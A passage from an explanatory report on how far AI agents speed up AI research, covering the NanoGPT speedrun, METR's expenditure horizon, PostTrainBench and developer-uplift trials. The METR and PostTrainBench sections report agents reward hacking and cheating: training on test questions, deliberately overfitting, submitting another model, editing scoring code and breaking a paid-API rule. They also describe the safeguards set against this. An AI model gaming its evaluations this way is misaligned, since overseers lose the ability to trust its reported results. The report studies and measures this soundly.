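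Some customers reported far larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, after a search that covered about 6,000 programs over three weeks, according to InfoQ. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got a roughly fourfold speed-up in training and running models of the forces between atoms. The most likely explanation for the gap between 1% and 100% is how well the code was already tuned. Google employs specialists to tune Gemini's training code, and most companies have no comparable staff. Klarna's result is therefore weak evidence of how much faster Gemini could train.

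Google opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and released it generally on 9 July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Google's service proposes programs, and the customer's own machines run and score them. InfoQ points out that all the performance figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. Google decides who can use AlphaEvolve, but the open-source project OpenEvolve offers the same general method.

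Google has since built MaxKernel, a more specialised tool in which a group of AI agents write TPU kernels using feedback from the compiler, the program that turns code into chip instructions. Voss (2026) reported in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* that it made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast as the human-written versions on average, and achieved a speedup of 1.58 times on 50 test tasks. These gains are much bigger than the 23% of 2025, but they apply to single kernels. If a kernel takes 5% of a training run, making it 2.32 times as fast cuts the run by 2.8%. A large saving would require similar improvements to the kernels that take up most of the time.

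### The NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders can check the results of the NanoGPT speedrun, unlike Google's figures. Contestants race to train a model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Loss here measures how badly the model predicts unseen web text. Contestants can change almost anything about the training method.

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the contest set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) rated the depth of the idea behind each record in its April note on the contest. Most of the speed-up came from fairly ordinary ideas, as the records rated shallow or moderate together multiplied the speed by about 21. One contributor gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released software library.

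Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. The first three systems, Hiverge, Locus and Aster, cut the record time by 1.3%, 0.9% and 1.6%, according to *Aster* (2026). Aster took eight iterations to cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by improving how kernels load data from memory and by avoiding repeated calculations. The fourth system, Station, found that one setting had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions shallow to moderate, but many recent human records are no deeper. The records omit failed attempts, the cost of the compute, and how much the person guided the work.

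### METR's expenditure horizon

A July study (METR, 2026) did account for cost. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more below that budget, and people achieve more above it. The measure assumes that agents' returns diminish faster than people's. If agents ever outperform people at every budget, there will be no horizon to measure.

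METR first estimated the cost of improvements made by people. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also asked a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled those estimates up because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

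METR then gave six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, one long run each. The agents started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and had five days, 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend on tokens and GPU time for experiments.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, which means the models had only selected lucky measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best with a real gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Each gain was roughly equal to one or two human contributions. Human work costs $2,500 per 1% gain, so the same $10,000 spent on people would have produced a gain of about 4%.

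The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to merge into the project, but those ideas produced only 50% to 60% of the speedup. GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds data to the chips impressed the maintainer most. Most of the rest was "fiddling with knobs". Some changes were a form of reward hacking, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. In earlier versions of the test, agents had tried to cheat more directly, so METR moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents could not edit.

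The results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost per 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 is more than METR spent on the run, so it is best treated as the cost of matching the agent's final result with human labour. METR thinks its $2,500 estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. For example, the estimate leaves out about 500 further hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. METR estimates only about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, for all contributors over two years, so counting such time could raise the human cost considerably and make the agents look better.

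The agents also spent money inefficiently. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to so many chips. METR expects that a better set-up would cut costs but not raise the maximum gain much.

A bigger limitation is that the agents worked alone. A laboratory could instead have an agent make the cheap improvements first, then switch to people once they would achieve more per additional dollar. Researchers could also work with the agent throughout, but METR did not measure how much faster that would be.

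### Results from newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* said METR had not tested Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing power and training tools, tested all three on a different track of the speedrun. On this track, the model and data are fixed, and contestants mainly change the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. The winner is the entry that reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

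Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human method needed 2,600.

| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of work | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
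| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record. At 24 hours, the fairest point of comparison, it had saved 280 steps and Opus 4.8 had saved 110. Two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so the lead is probably real. Prime Intellect attributes the differences between models mostly to experimental technique. Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the stronger ones repeated borderline tests, returned to ideas that had failed earlier, and removed changes that no longer helped.

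Fable 5's final result, 17% fewer steps, is much larger than the 1.5% improvement in METR's study, but Fable 5 had more room to improve. METR's agents started near the record, while Prime Intellect's started from a baseline that people already knew how to beat by 21%. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5 would probably have a longer expenditure horizon than Opus 4.8, but these results can't show how much longer because they measure steps, not seconds or dollars.

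An earlier experiment did start close to the record. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The agents relied heavily on other contestants' submissions. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

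Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology in which agents recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months. The agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-chip machine. An agent near the 10% mark would have matched about two weeks of human progress in that time, working several times faster than the contest's human community.

### Do small gains add up?

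Small savings can add up to a large one because each reduces the training time left after the earlier ones. Between records 19 and 82 of the speedrun, no single change cut training time by more than 8%, and the average cut was about 1.3%, but together they cut it by 57%.

The rest of the field is also improving. METR's April note cites two analyses that found the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 falls by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 each year. At that rate, a one-off saving of 1% equals about a week of ordinary progress. To double the pace, AI systems would have to find about fifty such savings a year on top of what people find.

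#### From small models to large ones

Google measured the saving on Gemini on the model it wanted to train, so it didn't need to extrapolate. The speedrun's model is about a thousandth of the size of a large language model, and some tricks that help it won't help larger models. But Muon, an optimiser that a contributor invented for the speedrun, later helped to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR cites research suggesting that the largest efficiency gains come from methods whose benefits grow with scale, so a few such inventions could matter more than dozens of small adjustments.

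The agents have mostly found small adjustments. Opus 4.8's biggest gain came from shortening the training schedule and giving more of it to the last stage, and the right proportions may well differ for another model. The speedrun's maintainer expected the agents' changes to be less useful for other models, and Prime Intellect doubts that methods from this kind of contest would necessarily scale. The methods used to speed up data loading and fix bugs seem more likely to carry over, since an agent can profile or debug a large training program in the same way, even if the fixes differ.

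#### Whether the easy gains run out

For people, they ran out once and then the cost levelled off. The first 18 or so records cost only about $200 per 1%, because contributors were mostly importing techniques that others had already developed. After that the cost rose to about $2,500. METR describes the general pattern with a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β)

A is the speed of training, R is research effort, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Doubling the speed doubles the effort needed for the next 1% gain in speed if β is 1, and leaves it unchanged if β is 0. METR found that the effort per 1% gain barely changed as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β close to 0. The contributors gave the plausible explanation that good ideas were getting scarcer but their tools and intuition were improving. METR doubts that this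 would hold over a wider range, and the evidence comes largely from a language model's guesses about how long people worked.

Agents run out of new improvements sooner. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's test, but most were new combinations of the same few settings. For the newer models, each doubling of spending added about the same amount of speed, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 gained about as much as going from $500 to $1,000. METR suggests that each agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, which would explain why running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain. A better model can find more kinds. Fable 5 was still finding improvements after a week, and more than half of its 564-step saving came after the first day.

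People have also kept finding improvements. By August, about three months after Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, the best human submission needed only 2,600, though its contributors may well have used AI tools.

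## Can AI agents tune a model without human help?

AI agents can tune a small model for a single skill without human help. On most skills, though, the result is still worse than the developer's own tuned version, and agents have sometimes raised their scores by cheating.

### The PostTrainBench test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the whole job of tuning a model. Each agent got a pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. The agents were language models running in command-line software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, that let them write files, run programs and search the web. They worked with four small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) and seven benchmarks, 28 combinations in all. They could use any training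 method but were not allowed to train on the test questions, change the scoring code or submit a different model. Another language model checked each run for cheating, and a run that broke the rules got the untuned model's score.

In one run, Opus 4.5 was asked to make Gemma-3-4B better at HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. In the agent's first test, the untuned model solved none of 20 problems. The agent searched the web for suitable data, wrote a supervised fine-tuning script that used LoRA, and added a filter to keep HumanEval problems out of the training examples. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a training run. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing. After the agent downloaded the file, the model solved 28.7% of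 150 problems. A last training run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

The agent handled the crash well but managed its time badly. The first run was on pace to take almost 15 hours, which a person would probably have noticed within minutes.

The best agent in the March paper was Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The models it tuned averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untuned models and 51.1% for the developers' own tuned versions.

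| Benchmark | Skill | Untuned | Opus 4.6 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 1.7% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| HealthBench (easy subset) | Medical conversations | 9.5% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 12.8% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 20.4% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
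| BFCL | Function calling | 1.5% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Weighted average | | 7.5% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the developers' own tuning gained less:

weight of benchmark i ∝ 1 / (developers' score on i − untuned score on i)

AIME and GPQA therefore make up about 45% of the total, and function calling only about 7%. Function calling still accounted for roughly a third of Opus 4.6's gain because that score rose so much.

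Much of the early progress came from getting models to answer in the required form. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but the untuned models scored 8.5% because they often didn't answer in that form. An agent that only taught the models to name one of the four options would add about 3.7 points to the weighted average. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the untuned models averaged 18.1%. The best agent spent ten hours tuning the models and beat that score by about 5 points.

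### How uneven is the comparison?

The developers had far more compute. Rank and colleagues put official post-training at thousands of GPU-hours, against ten for the agent. But a developer has to produce one model that can chat, write code, handle many languages and refuse dangerous requests, while the agent prepared a separate copy for each benchmark and could ignore everything else. These differences favour opposite sides, so the agent's 23.2% against the developers' 51.1% doesn't mean that agents are about half as good as the developers' engineers. The score seems closer to a measure of competence at 28 narrow jobs than to a measure of broad post-training competence, as Epoch AI, which tracks the benchmark, describes it.

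Agents sometimes beat the developers' own tuned versions on narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max tuned Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where the model must turn a request into a correctly written call to a piece of software. Google's version scored 67%. An agent also tuned SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's version. The SmolLM3 result is more impressive because Hugging Face had trained its version for tool use, the skill being tested. A third win, 33% against 31% for Gemma on GPQA, is too small to count for much on a test of 448 questions.

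The 89% may be unreliable because GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the function-calling test itself, in runs on three of the four models. The public dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and the agent often failed to detect this. Runs caught doing this were given the untuned model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the check. Later agents have also averaged more than the developers' 85% on this benchmark, so the general finding looks sound even if the 89% is unreliable.

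### How agents cheated

Most agents mentioned the rules while working. In one run, Claude found that Qwen's own tuned model was good at function calling, reread its instructions and went back to the untuned one. But a wider check found that test questions, or material derived from them, had got into the training data in 23 cases across five agents.

Some agents cheated blatantly. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 pasted HumanEval problems into its training data, adding a suffix to the function names but leaving the logic and tests unchanged. In function-calling runs, it looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to match. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's own tuned model. In earlier trials with simpler instructions,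 a Codex agent had edited the scoring software.

Other violations look more like carelessness. Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, a mistake that a human researcher could easily make. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted about two and a half hours into a run that it was not allowed to generate training data through OpenAI's paid interface. Around the seventh hour, after a series of failures, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text that the model could see.

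Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most contamination flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues took this to suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. The evidence for a general pattern is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags. Still, a high score from an unsupervised agent needs checking. The checker in this study was a language model, so it could have missed cases or raised false alarms. A company tuning its own model has a better defence than PostTrainBench did because it can keep a private test set that the agent never sees.

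### The leaderboard since March

The agents in the paper were already improving quickly. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% two months later. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these results from the public leaderboard:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 36.2% |
| Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 32.9% |
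| Kimi K3 (Claude Code) | 32.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 27.2% |
| Grok 4.5 (Cursor) | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (OpenCode) | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 19.0% |

The list leaves out Fable 5 and anything newer, so the best agents today probably score higher. Small differences between rows mean little. For example, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes 33.8% for Opus 4.8. That figure comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which the PostTrainBench team released in July to make cheating harder.

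GPT-5.6 Sol's 36.2% is twice what the untuned models get from worked examples in a prompt, so better formatting can't fully explain it. The models it tuned averaged 94% on function calling, above the developers' 85%, and 64% on HumanEval, not far below the developers' 71%. About 60% of the remaining gap with the developers' scores comes from competition maths (7.5% against 29.2%) and creative writing (26.4% against 70.2%). Competition maths takes long chains of reasoning, which are hard to teach a small model in ten hours. Creative writing has no answer key, and PostTrainBench has another language model judge it.

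### What purpose-built systems add

Several groups have built systems specifically for tuning. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed procedure to follow. *TrainExplorer* made them try a wider range of methods, and Gao and colleagues trained the agents' underlying models to be better at tuning. The table shows PostTrainBench scores from the developers' own tests.

| System | Underlying model | Score without it | Score with it |
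|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 23.2% | 26.9% |
| AutoTrainess | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 31.7% | 39.0% |
| RSI-Dojo | Qwen3.5-9B | 7.7% | 16.5% |
| RSI-Dojo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.1% | 30.0% |

#### A fixed procedure

AutoTrainess gives an AI agent rules and ready-made tools based on the habits of experienced engineers. Before each experiment, the agent must identify the main problem in the previous results and define what would count as success. It then prepares data and checks that the examples match the benchmark's format. It must use one particular training package and start with a small trial run. After training, it runs the benchmark's own evaluation, reads 15 randomly chosen answers, and decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the prompt format. It records everything in a log.

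The gain of 3.7 points with GPT-5.4 is not much larger than the differences between separate tests of that model. GPT-5.4 with Codex scored 20.2% in the original paper and 19.0% on the leaderboard, while Yu and colleagues measured 23.2% before adding anything, on a different type of GPU. The gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash is twice as large and more convincing, and a weaker model would plausibly benefit more from instructions.

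Yu and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time, using only Qwen3-4B. The full procedure scored 32.6% and no procedure scored 26.7%. Strangely, removing the training tools lowered the score to 20.2%, well below the score with no procedure. Removing the evaluation tools or the log lowered it to about 24%. The parts depend heavily on each other, the results are noisy, or, quite possibly, both.

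#### A wider search

An agent left to itself tends to keep adjusting its first idea. *TrainExplorer* measured how often agents changed the training objective or the source of data from one training run to the next. Claude Code with GLM-5.2 did so 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer using the same model.

In TrainExplorer, a planning agent first searches a library of more than 300 papers on post-training and picks methods that suit the task. Then one agent proposes a change, another writes and runs the code, and a critic compares the result with that of the experiment it was based on. Each experiment changes only one component, so if the score goes up, that change is the likely reason. A general-purpose agent might add new training examples and alter how the software packs them in the same run, making it unclear which change helped. On Qwen3-1.7B, the full system scored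 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning stage and 34.2% without the one-change rule.

TrainExplorer's 39.0% is the highest score in any of these tests, and it beats GPT-5.6 Sol working in ordinary Codex. In this case, a better search method helped more than a stronger model. The score may be slightly too high, because the system picks its final model by its score on the same questions that decide the result. It tests that model three more times, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't eliminate it, and AIME carries more than a fifth of the total weight with only 30 questions.

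Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TREX*, organise the search as a tree. A Researcher agent reads papers and plans an experiment, usually with three to five variants, and an Executor agent writes the code and runs it on a GPU cluster. Every experiment is a node in the tree, and later experiments branch off from it. To decide which node to build on next, the system gives each one a value:

value of node = Q/N + c × √(ln N_parent / N)

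N is the number of times the search has visited the node, N_parent is the same count for its parent, and Q is the total reward from the node's visits, so Q/N is the average reward. The other term is larger for nodes the search has rarely visited, and c sets its weight. Suppose c is 0.5 and the parent has had five visits. A branch with four visits and an average reward of 0.6 has a value of 0.92, while a branch with one visit and a reward of 0.5 has a value of 1.13. The system would try the less explored branch next, even though its average reward is lower.

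TREX has no comparable PostTrainBench score. Ma and colleagues tested it on FT-Bench, their own set of ten fine-tuning tasks from papers and competitions, and report that on several tasks it improved models more than recipes designed by human experts did. In their molecule-generation example, they compare a Qwen model that TREX tuned with Llama models that people tuned, so part of the difference may come from the starting models.

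#### Training the agent itself

Gao and colleagues treated tuning as a skill a model can learn from examples. They built RSI-Dojo, a collection of 281 practice tasks, by automatically turning datasets from research papers and an evaluation library into tasks with working scoring scripts. They kept a task only if GPT-5-mini beat the untuned Qwen3-4B on it by at least 10 points, since otherwise there would be little for an agent to improve. Stronger models then attempted the tasks. Gao and colleagues discarded attempts that cheated, showed bad habits or failed to improve the model, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the remaining 324.

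Much of the gain came from basic reliability. Before this training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had at least one successful training run in 15 of the 28 PostTrainBench settings and improved the final score in 11. Afterwards, it had a successful run in all 28 and improved the score in 26. Its score of 30.0% is slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% and GLM-5.2's 29.5% in the same tests. A few hundred good examples seem to be enough to pass on much of this skill to a fairly small open-weight model. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. On a shorter version of the benchmark, the model scored 53% when its examples had passed checks on both behaviour and results, but 31% or 26% with just one of those checks.

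The agents had some help. Gao and colleagues downloaded useful datasets in advance, including ones that other models had used in published PostTrainBench runs, so the agents had less searching to do.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4% in the same tests without any RSI-Dojo training. In ten of its runs it used distillation, training the small model on the output of a larger one. PostTrainBench allows distillation, and developers use it too, but it can't improve a model that is already better than every model it could learn from.

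### Can agents build an RL pipeline?

In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, always after supervised fine-tuning and with a simple grader that checked the final answer. The agents tended to write successive versions of the same kind of script with different data or settings, up to ten versions in some cases.

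This was partly a sensible response to the test. Suppose an agent uses GRPO to train an untuned model on AIME problems, with eight attempts at each, and the model succeeds 1.7% of the time. For at least 87% of the problems, all eight attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing from them. Generating the attempts would also use up much of a ten-hour budget on one GPU. It is better to train the model on examples first. Sonnet 4.6, which used RL most, scored only 16.4% overall, though this reflects Sonnet's ability more than the value of RL.

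PostTrainBench leaves the method open, so it can't easily distinguish an agent that is unable to do RL from one that chooses not to. Agent² RL-Bench, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, makes RL the task. According to Gao and colleagues, agents have to design, write, debug and run an RL pipeline within a fixed workspace and budget.

PostTrainBench results suggest that agents can run RL with a simple grader but rarely choose it unprompted. On HumanEval, for example, *TrainExplorer* reports that Claude Code reached its best score after about 4.3 hours, then spent the rest of the run changing the data mixture for supervised fine-tuning without improving further. The TrainExplorer system, using the same underlying model, tried both supervised fine-tuning and RL. Neither case involved designing a grader for a task without clear right answers, which is probably the hardest part of RL to automate.

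None of the PostTrainBench agents had a tuning service such as Tinker to handle the hardware, which would have made RL easier.

### The Inkling 2 Small demonstration

Thinking Machines Lab's launch post *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (5 November 2026) lists "autoresearch" among the model's capabilities. In a demonstration that month, Inkling 2 Small reportedly cut Qwen3.5-4B's prediction error by about 15% by fine-tuning it, which took 4 hours 17 minutes and cost $426.

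At the $150 an hour that METR assumes for skilled work, $426 would pay for less than three hours of an engineer's time. It would also buy about 580 million tokens of training at Tinker's November price, though some of the money presumably went to sampling and to Inkling 2 Small's own reasoning. The cost is high compared with PostTrainBench, where running Opus 4.6 on all 28 combinations cost about $600 to $750 in model fees and up to $840 in GPU rental, or less than $60 per tuned model.

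The 15% drop in "prediction error" is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the term means the loss that training directly reduces, almost any competent run on relevant data would lower it, and a person with a standard script might have achieved the same for a few dollars. A lower loss also doesn't show that the model became more useful or kept its other abilities, and one successful run can't show how often such runs fail. The agent was also a large model tuning a much smaller one, which falls far short of a model building its own successor.

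An earlier demonstration came closer to that. In July, Thinking Machines Lab published a log in which the first Inkling model ran a fine-tuning job on itself in about 27 minutes. The log records an improvement on the chosen objective, after which Inkling arranged for a supervising program to restart it as the new version. This shows that the mechanical steps of self-tuning work, but not that the new Inkling was any better at tuning models, which a feedback loop would need. Gao and colleagues didn't test this either, but plan to once their models are stronger.

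### What still needs people?

Agents can now do most of the engineering needed to tune small models. They write the training script, fix crashes and get the model to answer in the right format. The four strongest general models that Gao and colleagues tested each completed at least one successful training run in every setting.

Agents are weaker at deciding what to try next. Only 21% of GPT-5.5's 522 training iterations in those tests brought an improvement, compared with 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 202. There is no human figure for comparison, and many human ideas also fail. Failed experiments use little computing power on a model with 4 billion weights, but one run on a large model may occupy thousands of chips for days, so a laboratory would want a person to review the plan first.

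Agents also judge poorly when to stop. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex had ten hours but typically finished within two or three. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

People also help before the run starts. AutoTrainess depends on rules that engineers wrote, and TrainExplorer's library depends on papers that researchers published. Gao and colleagues examined 100 sessions by strong models and found 23 in which the tuned model failed to stop writing when it should have, and 22 with too little training data. They then added written advice about such mistakes, which someone had to spot first. A second sample of 100 sessions had 14 cases of the first problem and 3 of the second.

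People also still supply the goal and the grader, as they do with a tuning service. In PostTrainBench, each agent starts with a benchmark that experts built and a scoring script. An agent can help write the grader, but if it also trains the model and reports the score, nobody independent has checked the result.

The largest gap is between tuning for one benchmark and producing a model for general use. Developers have to improve many skills at once, and training that helps one can damage another. PostTrainBench scores each tuned model only on its target benchmark, so an agent's score doesn't fall if a model that is excellent at function calling has become worse at everything else. All of the PostTrainBench results also come from models with at most 4 billion weights, and *TrainExplorer* lists larger models, training across many machines and general-purpose post-training as open questions.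 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader in the table above, below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement at release.

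## How does time saved on tuning turn into faster capability growth?

Usually only part of the time saved on tuning turns into faster capability growth. A tool may do one tuning task ten times as fast as a person. A researcher's overall productivity normally rises by less than that, because tuning is only part of the job and researchers spend some of the saved time on less important work. Research across the laboratory normally speeds up by even less, because its researchers share a limited supply of chips.

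In an extreme example, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls in October 2026 that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reported that METR found the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a capability index. METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them.

A code optimiser that reduces the computing power needed for experiments frees chips for the whole laboratory, even if it saves researchers no time.

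### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial is better evidence than a poll because it compares measured working times with and without AI. METR (2026) reports that in its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had thought AI was making them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust self-reports. The slowdown itself is a poor guide to the present because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's coding agents.

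METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, though the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

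METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A few such omissions can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All ten take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a speed-up of 1.9. If the developer leaves the last task out of the trial, the results will show no speed-up.

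METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Trials like this get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

### What technical workers report

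Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of the work in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent without AI it would take to replace the respondent with AI. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2.

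AI can speed up people's work more than it raises the value of their output, because it also changes what they choose to do. Suppose a researcher does in a 40-hour week what would once have taken 120 hours, a threefold speed-up. If dashboards and other extras that hardly matter to the project account for 50 of those 120 hours, the week's output is worth about 70 hours of ordinary work, or 1.75 times as much as before.

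Value is closer to what researcher uplift is meant to measure, but harder to judge. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

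The trend in the answers may be more reliable than their level. On one of the questions about value, the median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, which respondents estimated from memory, and 2 for March 2026. They expected 2.5 by March 2027.

### Work merged into OpenAI's Codex

Epoch AI studied finished work by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each accepted change, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

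On 8.2% of these working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unassisted, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. The earlier figure comes from only two days out of 101, but the share was also low, at around 1%, in the second half of 2025, so the increase looks real. On about three-quarters of days in the latest quarter, contributors produced less than 12 hours' worth.

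Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, and a longer change isn't necessarily more useful. The estimates are also rough, with the highest of the three 2.5 times the lowest for a typical change.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code has the same weakness, because more code doesn't mean equally more research. Kwa tried to work out how much more it does mean. The simplest version of the argument, published in July 2026, uses this formula:

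Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

Y is useful research output, N is the amount of code, and O is the amount of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at 0.5 and assumes that AI helps only with code, so O stays the same. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much output.

Economists call this formula Cobb-Douglas. It assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. This elasticity measures how well one input can replace the other. It is 0 if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and taxi drivers, because extra taxis add nothing without extra drivers. It is very high if one input can replace the other almost completely, like two brands of petrol.

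Nobody knows the right σ for code and other research work, but Kwa found that it makes little difference once we know that code output rose eightfold:

| Elasticity σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If researchers write eight times as much code, the uplift is similar whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, they have little reason to write that much unless coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers move most of their time into coding.

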